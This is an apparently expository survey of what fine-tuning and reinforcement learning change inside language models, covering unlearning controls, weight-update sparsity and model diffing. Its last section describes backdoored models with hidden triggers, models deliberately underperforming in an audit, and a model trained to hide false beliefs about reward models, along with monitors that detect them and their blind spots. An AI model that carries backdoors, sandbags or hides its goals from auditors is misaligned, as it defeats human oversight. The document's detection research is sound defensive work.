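Research on unlearning, which tries to remove selected knowledge from a trained model, needs the same kind of control. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the ideal comparison as a model retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. If further training on harmless text restores the knowledge in the unlearned model but does not produce it in the retrained one, unlearning only hid it.

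In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such controls at a realistic size. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. A keyword filter removed 8–9% of the documents. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens about the missing topic. Other researchers have consistently undone safeguards added after pretraining with no more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

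O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to the topic. The filtered models' scores on the topic stayed the same, but circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's internal activity on unwanted topics, quickly stopped working. The recovery of that knowledge is stronger evidence of latent ability than relearning speed, because the new text didn't contain it.

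When the filter is less complete, the control may have learned some of the material during pretraining. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from pretraining in several ways and used an unlearning method called RMU for comparison. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model pretrained without medical documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. A model pretrained with those documents, but with a placeholder for each word that a classifier marked as medical, needed 13 times as many. How much faster an unlearned model seems to relearn therefore depends on how thorough the filter was.

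How quickly a model learns also depends on more than whether it already has the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from pretraining, but at every 50th step they used some of them to push the model towards worse predictions. The table covers models with about a billion parameters. Starting loss is how much worse each model was on medical questions than an unfiltered model. The last column gives the amount of medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

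| Model | Starting loss | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Documents removed | +1.27 | 100,000 |
| Medical words removed | +3.04 | 230,000 |
| Documents removed, then RMU | +4.69 | 150,000 |
| Documents removed, with active suppression | +4.09 | 2,090,000 |

Active suppression made learning about 20 times slower than removing the documents alone, so training can create resistance to learning that doesn't depend on how much a model knows. RMU started with the highest loss but recovered quickly, so starting loss is also a poor guide to how fast a model will learn. Learning was slightly slower after RMU than after document filtering, unlike in Rathi and Radford's experiment, probably because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model trained without the medical documents, which had little knowledge to hide.

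The first row also shows why the choice of test matters. A hundred thousand tokens is about as long as one book, which can't contain most of medicine, so the model had probably learned mainly how medical papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues instead measured answers to questions about the missing topic, which may largely explain why their filtered models resisted fine-tuning so much longer.

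Controls can also show that an ability is really gone. *UNO* (2025) tested whether image generators that had unlearned one class of picture could relearn it from 20 examples in 50 training steps. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced less of the missing class than a retrained control did, but on photographs of faces, every one produced more. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) pretrained a language model to store a topic in a designated set of weights that could later be removed. Removing them made the topic harder to relearn than ordinary unlearning did.

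### Fine-tuning that teaches new facts

Fine-tuning can also do more than bring out what a model already has. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) asked models the same factual questions with many different prompts. They called a fact known if the model always answered correctly and unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on known facts that were not in the training set.

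| Weights trained | Facts in training | Unknown facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | known and unknown | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward blocks | known and unknown | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention blocks | known and unknown | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All | known only | – | 95.8% |

The model learned nearly all of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on old ones fell about 15 points from its peak during training. Within one or two passes through the data, it had picked up the question format and answered questions about known facts almost perfectly. It learned the unknown facts more slowly, and its accuracy on old facts began to fall as it learned them.

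A model may already store a fact that it never produces, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the model on facts they had invented, such as that a city called Bergadena is in Greece. The model learned all the invented facts, even when there were a million of them. With a million city-like names, its accuracy on old facts fell by 39 points. When the places had random codes for names instead, accuracy fell by at most 4 points, however many facts were added.

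These results suggest that the forgetting came from interference between similar names, not from a lack of room. Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's memory as a matrix that turns a vector k for each place into an answer. Learning a new fact with learning rate η then changes the scores for an old one by

η × (a term that depends on the answers) × (k_new · k_old)

The change is zero if the two vectors are perpendicular, which is the condition for the orthogonal updates described earlier. A penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model also reduced forgetting, from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts.

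The experiment with random codes is good evidence of free capacity. If the answers were spread evenly over 200 countries, a million of these facts would contain about 7.6 million bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of 2 bits per parameter, the model can hold about 3 billion bits, so the new facts would need about 0.25% of its storage. But Kaplan and colleagues tested for damage only with questions about known facts, so the model may have lost something else.

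A change in which neurons best separate two kinds of prompt doesn't show that fine-tuning has taught a model a new ability. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, picked the 200 neurons that best separated two kinds of prompt in the base and instruction-tuned versions of two small models. Only 8.5% to 29% of the neurons selected in an instruction-tuned model were also selected in its base model. Two of the three tasks were naming capital cities and matching verbs to their subjects, which base models can normally do already, and the overlap was low for those too.

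### How much information an update carries

Speed and scores are indirect measures of how much fine-tuning has added. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure it in bits. A model's loss on an example, in the right units, is the number of bits needed to communicate the correct answer to someone who has the same model. Their measure adds up how much worse the model did on each new example than it does at the end:

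EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L_final)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L_final is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples.

Suppose two models start at 3 bits per example and finish at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. The first reaches 0.5 after ten examples, so its EDL is about 10 × 2.5 = 25 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000, with an average excess of 1.25 bits per example, so its EDL is about 1,250 bits. One would expect the first pattern if the ability was latent. Donoway and colleagues warn that learning the answer format can also produce a quick early drop, and recommend scoring only the answer.

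This measure would miss the learning of Kaplan and colleagues' invented facts. Learning where Bergadena is doesn't help a model locate any other invented city, so the loss on fresh examples hardly improves and the EDL stays near zero. Donoway and colleagues make the same point about random labels.

A more direct approach is to compress the update. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, published in November 2026, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with LoRA and then stored the correction in ever smaller files. They looked for the smallest file that kept at least 90% of the benefit:

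benefit kept = (L₀ − L_r) ÷ (L₀ − L_full)

L₀ is the loss of the original model, L_full the loss with the full correction, and L_r the loss with the compressed one. Training sets with more distinct content needed larger files. The file size needed for the same training set could vary greatly between base models, and so could the ranking of training sets by file size. This would make sense if some base models had already learned more of the material, though the file sizes don't prove it.

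The amount by which the weights change is a poor substitute for this measure. At about one bit per stored number, one compression method reproduced the weights slightly more accurately than another but kept only 3% of the benefit, while the other kept 86%. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) found a similar mismatch in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, where they edited a behaviour out of five models. Supervised fine-tuning then reversed 69% of the edit's effect on average, but almost none of its change to the weights.

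In another experiment, David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with the right final answers but explanations taken from other problems. Its score on school maths fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. Heavily compressing the correction raised the score to 82.9%, above the original model's. Even a rank-1 correction with one bit per number reached 81.4%. Mismatched explanations can't have taught the model much mathematics, so the improvement probably came mostly from ability it already had. Much of the recovery came from making the correction smaller, which suggests the full version had pushed the model too far in a partly useful direction.

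### Telling a revived ability from a new one

Suppose a model could not translate into Welsh before fine-tuning but can afterwards. Five measurements would help to tell whether fine-tuning revived the ability or placed it in free capacity:

1. Search the original model for the ability, using many prompts with examples and linear classifiers on its internal activity. Good translations would show that the ability was latent. Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the search may have missed it.
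2. Fine-tune on part of the vocabulary and test the rest. If the model translates words that it can't work out from the fine-tuning data, it must have known them before.
3. Fine-tune a control that never saw Welsh, and compare how many tokens each model needs to reach the same translation score. If both need about the same, the ability was probably new or had been lost.
4. Compress the update. A file of one million bits can't contain ten million bits of new vocabulary, so the rest must come from the original model. A large file is harder to interpret, because the compression may be inefficient.
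5. Test the model's other abilities for losses. If Welsh is new and nothing else got worse, the model had free capacity for it. To find out where, one could undo the changes to previously idle neurons, or along spare directions, and see whether the Welsh disappears.

The third measurement takes the most compute, because it requires a second pretraining run. O'Brien and colleagues have released matching filtered and unfiltered models, but only for one topic. The second measurement requires no other model and works well for vocabulary or facts, which a model can't guess. It works less well for a general skill such as reasoning, because practice on some problems can teach a model to solve others.

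Unlearning might also help show whether an ability is old or new. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) applied the same unlearning method to knowledge from pretraining and knowledge from fine-tuning in two models that handle images and text. The fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much more quickly. An ability that is unusually easy to remove may therefore be a recent addition, but it could also be an old ability behind a fragile wrapper, so this test would need a control as well.

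## Reinforcement learning that changes few weights

Compressing an update shows how little of it a new behaviour needs, but a simpler measurement is to count the weights that training changed. Reinforcement learning can raise a language model's maths score by 20 points while leaving most of its stored weights exactly as they were. Much of this pattern comes from how computers round numbers, and the rest has more than one explanation, so it doesn't establish that the new ability went into a small spare part of the network.

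In the most common version of this training, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Researchers call this on-policy training, because the model learns from its own current output. In supervised fine-tuning, the example answers usually come from another source.

### Counting the weights that changed

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared ten public models with the checkpoints from which their reinforcement learning had started. The developers had used seven algorithms, including DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96.0% of a model's weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reinforcement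 learning started directly from a base model, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps.

Nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, apart from the normalization layers, which hardly changed. By contrast, *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of the changes were in the middle layers.

The updates also had nearly full rank, averaging more than 99% of the maximum. An update can change few weights and still have full rank. For example, adding 0.1 to each weight on the diagonal of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of the weights, but the update has rank 1,000, whereas adding 0.1 to every weight is an update of rank 1, the same rank as the smallest LoRA correction.

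Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the starting checkpoint, but updated only the weights that had changed the first time. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an on-policy method. Compared with full training, 94.0% of the final weights were equal for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and all were within 0.0001. Average test scores were about two points higher than after full training. The tolerance of 0.0001 is generous, though, because at the learning rate they used, a weight needs about 200 steps in the same direction to move that far.

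Different runs also tended to change the same weights. Two runs with different random seeds each changed about 37% of the weights, and these sets overlapped by about 60%, compared with about 37% expected by chance. When the seed, data and algorithm all differed, PRIME changed 59% of the weights that DPO had changed, compared with 23% expected by chance.

### Unchanged weights are still in use

A weight that training does not change can still be essential. Suppose a neuron has weights of 2, 1 and 0.5, and each of its inputs is 1, so its weighted sum is 3.5. If reinforcement learning raises the last weight to 0.6, the sum becomes 3.6, and the two unchanged weights contribute 3.0 of it.

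The count therefore can't show how many weights are idle or removable, or whether the changed weights were idle beforehand. In PackNet, the engineer checked that the network could do without certain weights before giving them to a new task, but nobody made that check here.

### How rounding hides small changes

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the small number of changed weights is a surface effect. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If training adds 0.00004 to a stored weight of 0.02002, the result rounds back to 0.02002 and the change disappears. If it adds 0.00008, the weight moves to the next value, 0.02014.

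Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, where small changes can accumulate until they are large enough to alter the less precise weights, though this can take many steps. At the learning rate Zhu and colleagues used, 0.000001, Adam needs about 60 steps in the same direction to move a weight by 0.00006, half the gap between neighboring values at the lower precision. If the steps go in random directions, it needs about 60², or 3,600. Many of these training runs last only a few hundred steps, so most weights of this size could look untouched even if every one received a gradient at every step.

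*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares number formats while training a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Format | Weights changed in an average step |
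|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| float16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

These figures are for single steps, and more weights change over a whole run. Still, the figures rule out the idea that training ignores most of the network. *Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the original researchers, also attributes the pattern to near-zero updates combined with rounding.

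Rounding may explain the results of the repeated training runs too. The model computes its answers with the rounded weights, so changes that exist only in the 32-bit copy don't affect the answers. Freezing the weights whose rounded values never changed should therefore make little difference. Rounding would also cause some overlap between runs in which weights change, because small weights have finer rounding steps and change more easily in every run.

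The original count could also miss small changes, because it treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. For weights below about 0.002, bfloat16 can represent smaller differences than that. Mukherjee and colleagues also report the results with a much stricter tolerance. KTO, PPO, DPO and PRIME are all training algorithms.

| Model | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged, tolerance 0.00000001 |
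|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 2 7B, PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5% | 68.1% |

Zhu and colleagues used an exact comparison on mostly newer models and found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–19% unchanged. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning, 36% and 38%, came from models trained on a broad mixture of maths, code, science and logic puzzles.

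Reinforcement learning changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, even though both use the same number format. One reason is that engineers usually choose a smaller learning rate for reinforcement learning, because large steps make it unstable. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

The training data also seem to matter. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left about 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Some of the models compared were public models from other groups, so their training settings may also have differed.

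The choice of optimizer can greatly affect how many weights change. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths with Adam and with plain gradient descent. Adam changed about 9% of the weights and plain gradient descent about 0.01%. Their average test scores were nearly the same, at 69.5% and 70.0% respectively, so the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. Adam probably changes more weights because it rescales each weight's gradient, which makes small updates large enough not to be lost to rounding.

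### The three-gate account

Zhu and colleagues don't think rounding is the whole explanation. They describe three "gates" that together determine which weights visibly change.

The first gate limits the size of each step. On-policy training shifts probability among answers that the model already gives, so one step can't move its output probabilities very far. The usual measure of this movement is the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. For a small weight change Δ it is approximately

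KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

The Fisher information F plays the same role here as the Hessian does for spare directions. If a step may cause a divergence of at most K, it can go a distance of √(2K/λ) along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ. With K = 0.0002, this distance is 0.01 where λ is 4, and ten times as long, 0.1, in a flatter direction where λ is 0.04.

Many algorithms add an explicit penalty on KL divergence, but Mukherjee and colleagues found that training left nearly as many weights unchanged without it (68.8%) as with it (69.8%). Zhu and colleagues argue that on-policy training limits each step even without the penalty.

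The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model. Zhu and colleagues propose that training steers these small steps away from the strongest directions of the weight matrices and towards directions of low curvature. The third gate is rounding, which hides the smallest changes.

The formula allows longer steps in flat directions, but doesn't show that training takes them. Measuring curvature directly would have taken too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues instead rebuilt each weight matrix from its strongest singular directions alone and called the largest numbers in the result "principal weights". Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these than expected by chance. It also rotated the strongest directions much less than supervised fine-tuning did, including in a comparison of two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar maths scores.

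Neither result establishes that training avoids the principal weights or the strongest directions. Principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a larger update before its rounded value changes, so rounding alone would make training appear to avoid them. A smaller update would also rotate the strongest directions less, whichever way it pointed.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained only some of the weights. When they trained the half that were most principal, the model moved away from its starting behaviour more slowly and learned less. Training only the non-principal or small weights, about 70% of the total, followed full training closely. This is better evidence because it shows which weights are sufficient for learning. But large weights are at a disadvantage here too, because a change to a large weight doesn't affect the model's calculations until it is big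 enough to survive rounding.

### Disrupting the pretrained geometry

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the pretrained model determines where changes occur by rewriting parts of Qwen3-4B without changing what it computed. Inside an attention block, one matrix produces a set of numbers and another multiplies them. Applying the same rotation to the numbers and to the weights that multiply them leaves the result unchanged. For example, the numbers (3, 4) with weights (1, 2) give 3 + 8 = 11. After a quarter turn, the numbers are (−4, 3) and the weights are (−2, 1), which again give 8 + 3 = 11.

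Zhu and colleagues rotated two layers in this way and also shuffled the order of the attention heads in one of them. After reinforcement learning, they compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the two altered layers but stayed high in the others. They call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry determines where updates go.

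The experiment shows that the positions of the changed weights depend on how the pretrained model arranges its weights. It is weaker evidence that training avoids strong directions, because a rotation doesn't remove them. The matrices keep the same singular values, and the strong directions are spread over different weights. Shuffling the heads would lower the overlap even if training changed each head as before. Rotation also changes which individual weights are large, and therefore which changes survive rounding. It would be more informative to reverse the rotation before comparing the two updates.

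### Training along a nearly straight line

Although the updates involve many weights, they can develop very simply over time. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, saved three Qwen models at every step of a 500-step run on maths problems. For each weight matrix, they recorded the change from its starting values at each step and found the single direction that best described these changes. Moving each matrix only along its direction preserved nearly all of the improvement. The distance moved along that direction grew almost linearly with the number of steps.

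This made later training predictable. Wei and colleagues fitted a straight line to the first 75 or 100 steps and used it to predict the weights at the end of the run. The table gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Before training | After 500 steps | Predicted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.2% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.0% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
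| Qwen3-8B | 73.9% | 88.5% | 87.4% |

Predictions further ahead were less reliable. For Qwen3-8B, extending the line from the first 50 steps to step 1,000 gave an accuracy of 22.7%. The best number of early steps to use also differed between models.

Wei and colleagues call these paths "rank-1", but this rank describes the path over time, so it doesn't contradict the finding that updates have nearly full rank. If training adds the same full-rank matrix at every step, the path is a straight line and the total update still has full rank.

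One might expect the straight path if training steadily strengthens something the model can already do. Later steps seem to add little that wasn't visible in the early ones. The path doesn't prove that the model already had the skill, because a new skill could also develop along a steady direction.

### Maths scores from 13 trained numbers

A stronger argument for latent ability comes from making the update extremely small. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, start from the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix W and train only a short list of numbers v₁ to vᵤ:

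W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the two strongest directions of W and their strengths, and the Pᵢ are small, fixed random matrices. Different weight matrices can share the same numbers, so the total can be as low as one.

Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same number of parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised fine-tuning 84%. Thirteen 16-bit parameters take up 26 bytes, which can't hold much mathematics, so nearly everything the model needed must already have been in its weights.

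Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contained the knowledge and training only had to change its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. Part of the gain may be even more superficial, because the starting score evidently depends a good deal on how the model is tested. Their results on harder problems list a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same model before training, taken from another group's evaluation. Compared with that score, training 13 numbers added less than four points on GSM8K, although it raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Full training raised that average to 55.2%.

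They also suggest why reinforcement learning needs fewer numbers. An example answer contains many details, without any indication of which ones matter. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. In the GSM8K experiment, the model made four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, and training fewer than five barely helped Llama. Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones. All the tests were in maths, where checkable answers make this kind of training easy.

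These updates also use the strongest directions of the weights, which Zhu and colleagues say reinforcement learning avoids. They found that PiSSA, a version of LoRA that starts in those directions, brought no clear gain and often made training collapse at high learning rates. The two findings are compatible if ordinary training tends to avoid the strong directions but can still succeed there when the update is small enough. In that case, the low-curvature directions make it easier to improve maths scores but aren't necessary.

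### Free capacity or redirected abilities?

The directions that raise a model's maths score can be spare only for other tasks, because moving along them changes the model's maths answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning on maths, science questions or tool use hardly lowered a small Qwen model's scores on unrelated tests, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially.

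The number of changed weights doesn't seem to explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither this number nor the size of the changes consistently predicted forgetting. The KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task was a much better predictor, accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize this divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did.

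Low forgetting is consistent with both explanations. Training could have put a new skill into free capacity, or it could have made an existing skill more likely to appear, similar to how small wrappers redirected counting in Jain and colleagues' networks.

The way reinforcement learning works favours the second explanation, at least early in training, because a model can only be rewarded for a correct answer that it sometimes gives. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, eight attempts will include at least one success about 8% of the time. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, training will almost never have a correct answer to reinforce. Longer training could still build a new skill in stages, as success on easier problems brings harder ones within reach.

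For short runs on maths with Qwen models, the evidence mainly suggests that training redirected existing abilities, since 26 bytes are too few to hold a new body of knowledge. This evidence doesn't show what longer training stores in the low-curvature directions. Fang and colleagues came closer to testing such directions by teaching models nine tasks in spare directions while preserving their maths ability, but the models may already have been partly able to do those tasks.

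Invented facts like those in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment would make a better test. An experimenter could make up 1,000 cities, assign each to one of 200 countries, and reward a model for guessing the right country. The answers amount to about 7,600 bits, 37 times as much as thirteen 16-bit numbers can hold. If the model learned them through changes confined to low-curvature directions and lost nothing else, those directions would have provided free capacity.

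The corresponding test for maths would compare a model pretrained with maths to a control pretrained without it. Both would receive the same reinforcement learning in low-curvature directions, on problems easy enough for the control to solve occasionally. If the control eventually improved as much as the other model, those directions could hold a new skill.

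## Finding what fine-tuning changed by comparing two models

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually can't see its training data. They can ask the model test questions, but they have to guess what to ask. If they also have the original model, they can compare the two, which researchers call model diffing. This can show that the weights changed, and it often gives a good idea of what the change is about. It doesn't measure how good the model has become at anything, so they still need tests for that.

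### Why test questions can miss a new behaviour

If a model gives dangerous advice on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts has a 90% chance of missing it. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, an article from the interpretability company Goodfire, notes that standard evaluations often miss such rare behaviours, which users then find after release.

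Other behaviours, called backdoors, stay hidden until something specific in the prompt triggers them. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained a small language model to mention whales whenever a certain string appeared in the prompt. The model mentioned whales in 94% of its answers to prompts with the string and in none of its other answers. An auditor who didn't know the string could ask thousands of ordinary questions without discovering this behaviour.

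*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming on certain tasks. Two were, and the auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Looking inside the modified model may not help if the auditor has too few examples of the behaviour. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) studied a model that complied with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. When their data included 313 harmful prompts with the trigger, a standard statistical method could separate these from other prompts by the model's internal activity, but it couldn't when the data included only ten.

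### Watch the Weights

An auditor who has both sets of weights can easily detect a change by comparing them number by number. This doesn't show whether the change matters, so the auditor also needs to find out what it does. Storing a model in a less precise number format alters many of its weights but may hardly affect its answers, while reinforcement learning can raise maths scores and leave most of the stored weights unchanged.

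Zhong and Raghunathan look for a few directions that dominate the difference between the weights. If ΔW is the new version of a weight matrix minus the old one, singular value decomposition splits it into separate effects:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction that the change adds to the output when the pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. The terms run from strongest to weakest. Here is an example with two inputs and two outputs:

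| | Old weights | New weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 2, 1 | 2.6, 0.92 | 0.6, −0.08 |
| Second output | 0, 3 | 0.8, 3.06 | 0.8, 0.06 |

For the input (1, 0), the output changes by (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. For the input (0, 1), it changes by (−0.08, 0.06), which has length 0.1. These two changes are perpendicular, so their lengths, 1 and 0.1, are the strengths, and the leading direction is u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). All four weights changed, but this direction accounts for 99% of the squared size of the change.

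Watch the Weights uses such directions to monitor a model while people use it:

1. In each layer, take the last matrix of the attention block and the last matrix of the feed-forward block, because these two add their results to the token's vector. Subtract the old version of each from the new one and keep the 20 leading output directions.
2. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's vector. This similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
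3. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside a recorded range, then widen the range to include it.

In the example, suppose similarities with u₁ on ordinary text range from −0.2 to 0.3. A token with the vector (3, 1) has a similarity of (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) ÷ √10, or about 0.82, which is outside that range, so the method flags the input.

False alarms become rarer as the number of inputs grows. For any one direction, an ordinary new input has a 1/n chance of scoring highest among n inputs and a 1/n chance of scoring lowest, so with t directions the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, this is 4%. Zhong and Raghunathan measured rates below 1% on backdoored models, probably because an unusual input tends to stand out along several directions at once.

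They tested nine groups of models with backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests. In eight of the groups, the method flagged at least 93% of the conversations that contained the trigger. In the ninth, it flagged 67%, which they attribute to the conversations they used to set the ranges.

The method also worked, though less consistently, on three models that had "unlearned" a topic, flagging 91%, 95% and 36% of conversations about that topic. In the model with the 36% rate, adjusting activity along the same directions restored 77% of its original performance on questions about hazardous biology, so the model evidently still contained much of that knowledge.

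The directions can also help describe what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, another language model summarized the conversations with the most extreme similarities to it. Emojis came up in the summaries for 2.3% of Qwen's directions, compared with 0.1% of OLMo's and 0.2% of Llama's. The researchers then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emojis in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method had correctly identified Qwen as the model that used emojis most, but OLMo and Llama each had only one or two emoji-related directions, which was too few to rank them.

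An audit of this kind finds only behaviours that occur in the conversations, so it misses a backdoor if no conversation contains the trigger.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use text that needn't have anything to do with the behaviour. They found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic shifts a model's internal activity even on unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, works as follows:

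1. Run both models on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts, and record each token's vector in the middle layer.
2. Subtract the original model's vectors from the fine-tuned model's, and average the differences separately for each of the five positions.
3. Translate each average difference into words, for example by inserting it into the model and recording which tokens the model then predicts.
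4. Add an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers ordinary prompts, which exaggerates whatever it learned.
5. Give the words and answers to an AI agent, which guesses what the fine-tuning was about and can check its guess by questioning both models.

Averaging removes the differences that depend on a particular text. If three texts give differences of (1.1, 0.4), (0.9, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1), their average is (1.0, 0.0), and only the constant shift remains.

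One of the test models had learned a preference for cats from training data containing only numbers. After the researchers added the difference between the two models' activity to this model's activity, its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist was about "cat coffee".

The evaluation covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned invented facts, and others had learned to give harmful advice or to keep a word secret in a guessing game. Another language model graded the agent's guesses from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of models for which the agent scored at least 2, which generally meant finding the broad topic or aim, and at least 4, which required specific details.

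| What the agent had | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Difference results and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Difference results and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The results alone were therefore much more useful than 50 questions. But the test models may have been unusually easy cases. Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by always slightly favouring cakes. To test this, they removed the shift from three models. All three became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

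Fine-tuning on more varied data left weaker traces, and general chat training left few or none. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models fine-tuned in the usual way.

### Diff Mining

Kocher and colleagues need neither the weights nor the internal activity, only the scores (called logits) that each model gives to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. The two models must divide text into the same tokens. With the recommended settings, Diff Mining has four steps:

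1. Take 1,000 ordinary web texts and stop after each of the first 30 tokens, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, subtract the original model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score.
3. List the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
4. Rank all tokens by how many of the 30,000 lists they appear in.

The method covers all possible next tokens, so it can detect a preference too weak to affect what the model writes. On models that had learned false facts about baking, it found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent given these words made better guesses. This held whether or not the training data also contained ordinary text.

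A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers had taught it 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which grade answers during training, and then trained it to hide them. Some teams of auditors had earlier failed to find these beliefs even after tens of hours of work. In the Diff Mining results, "AI" appeared in 61% of the lists, "Kotlin" (a programming language) in 15% and "chocolate" in 12.5%. By chance, a given token would appear in about 0.1% of the lists, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000. One hidden belief was that reward models dislike a certain feature of Kotlin code, and another was that they prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

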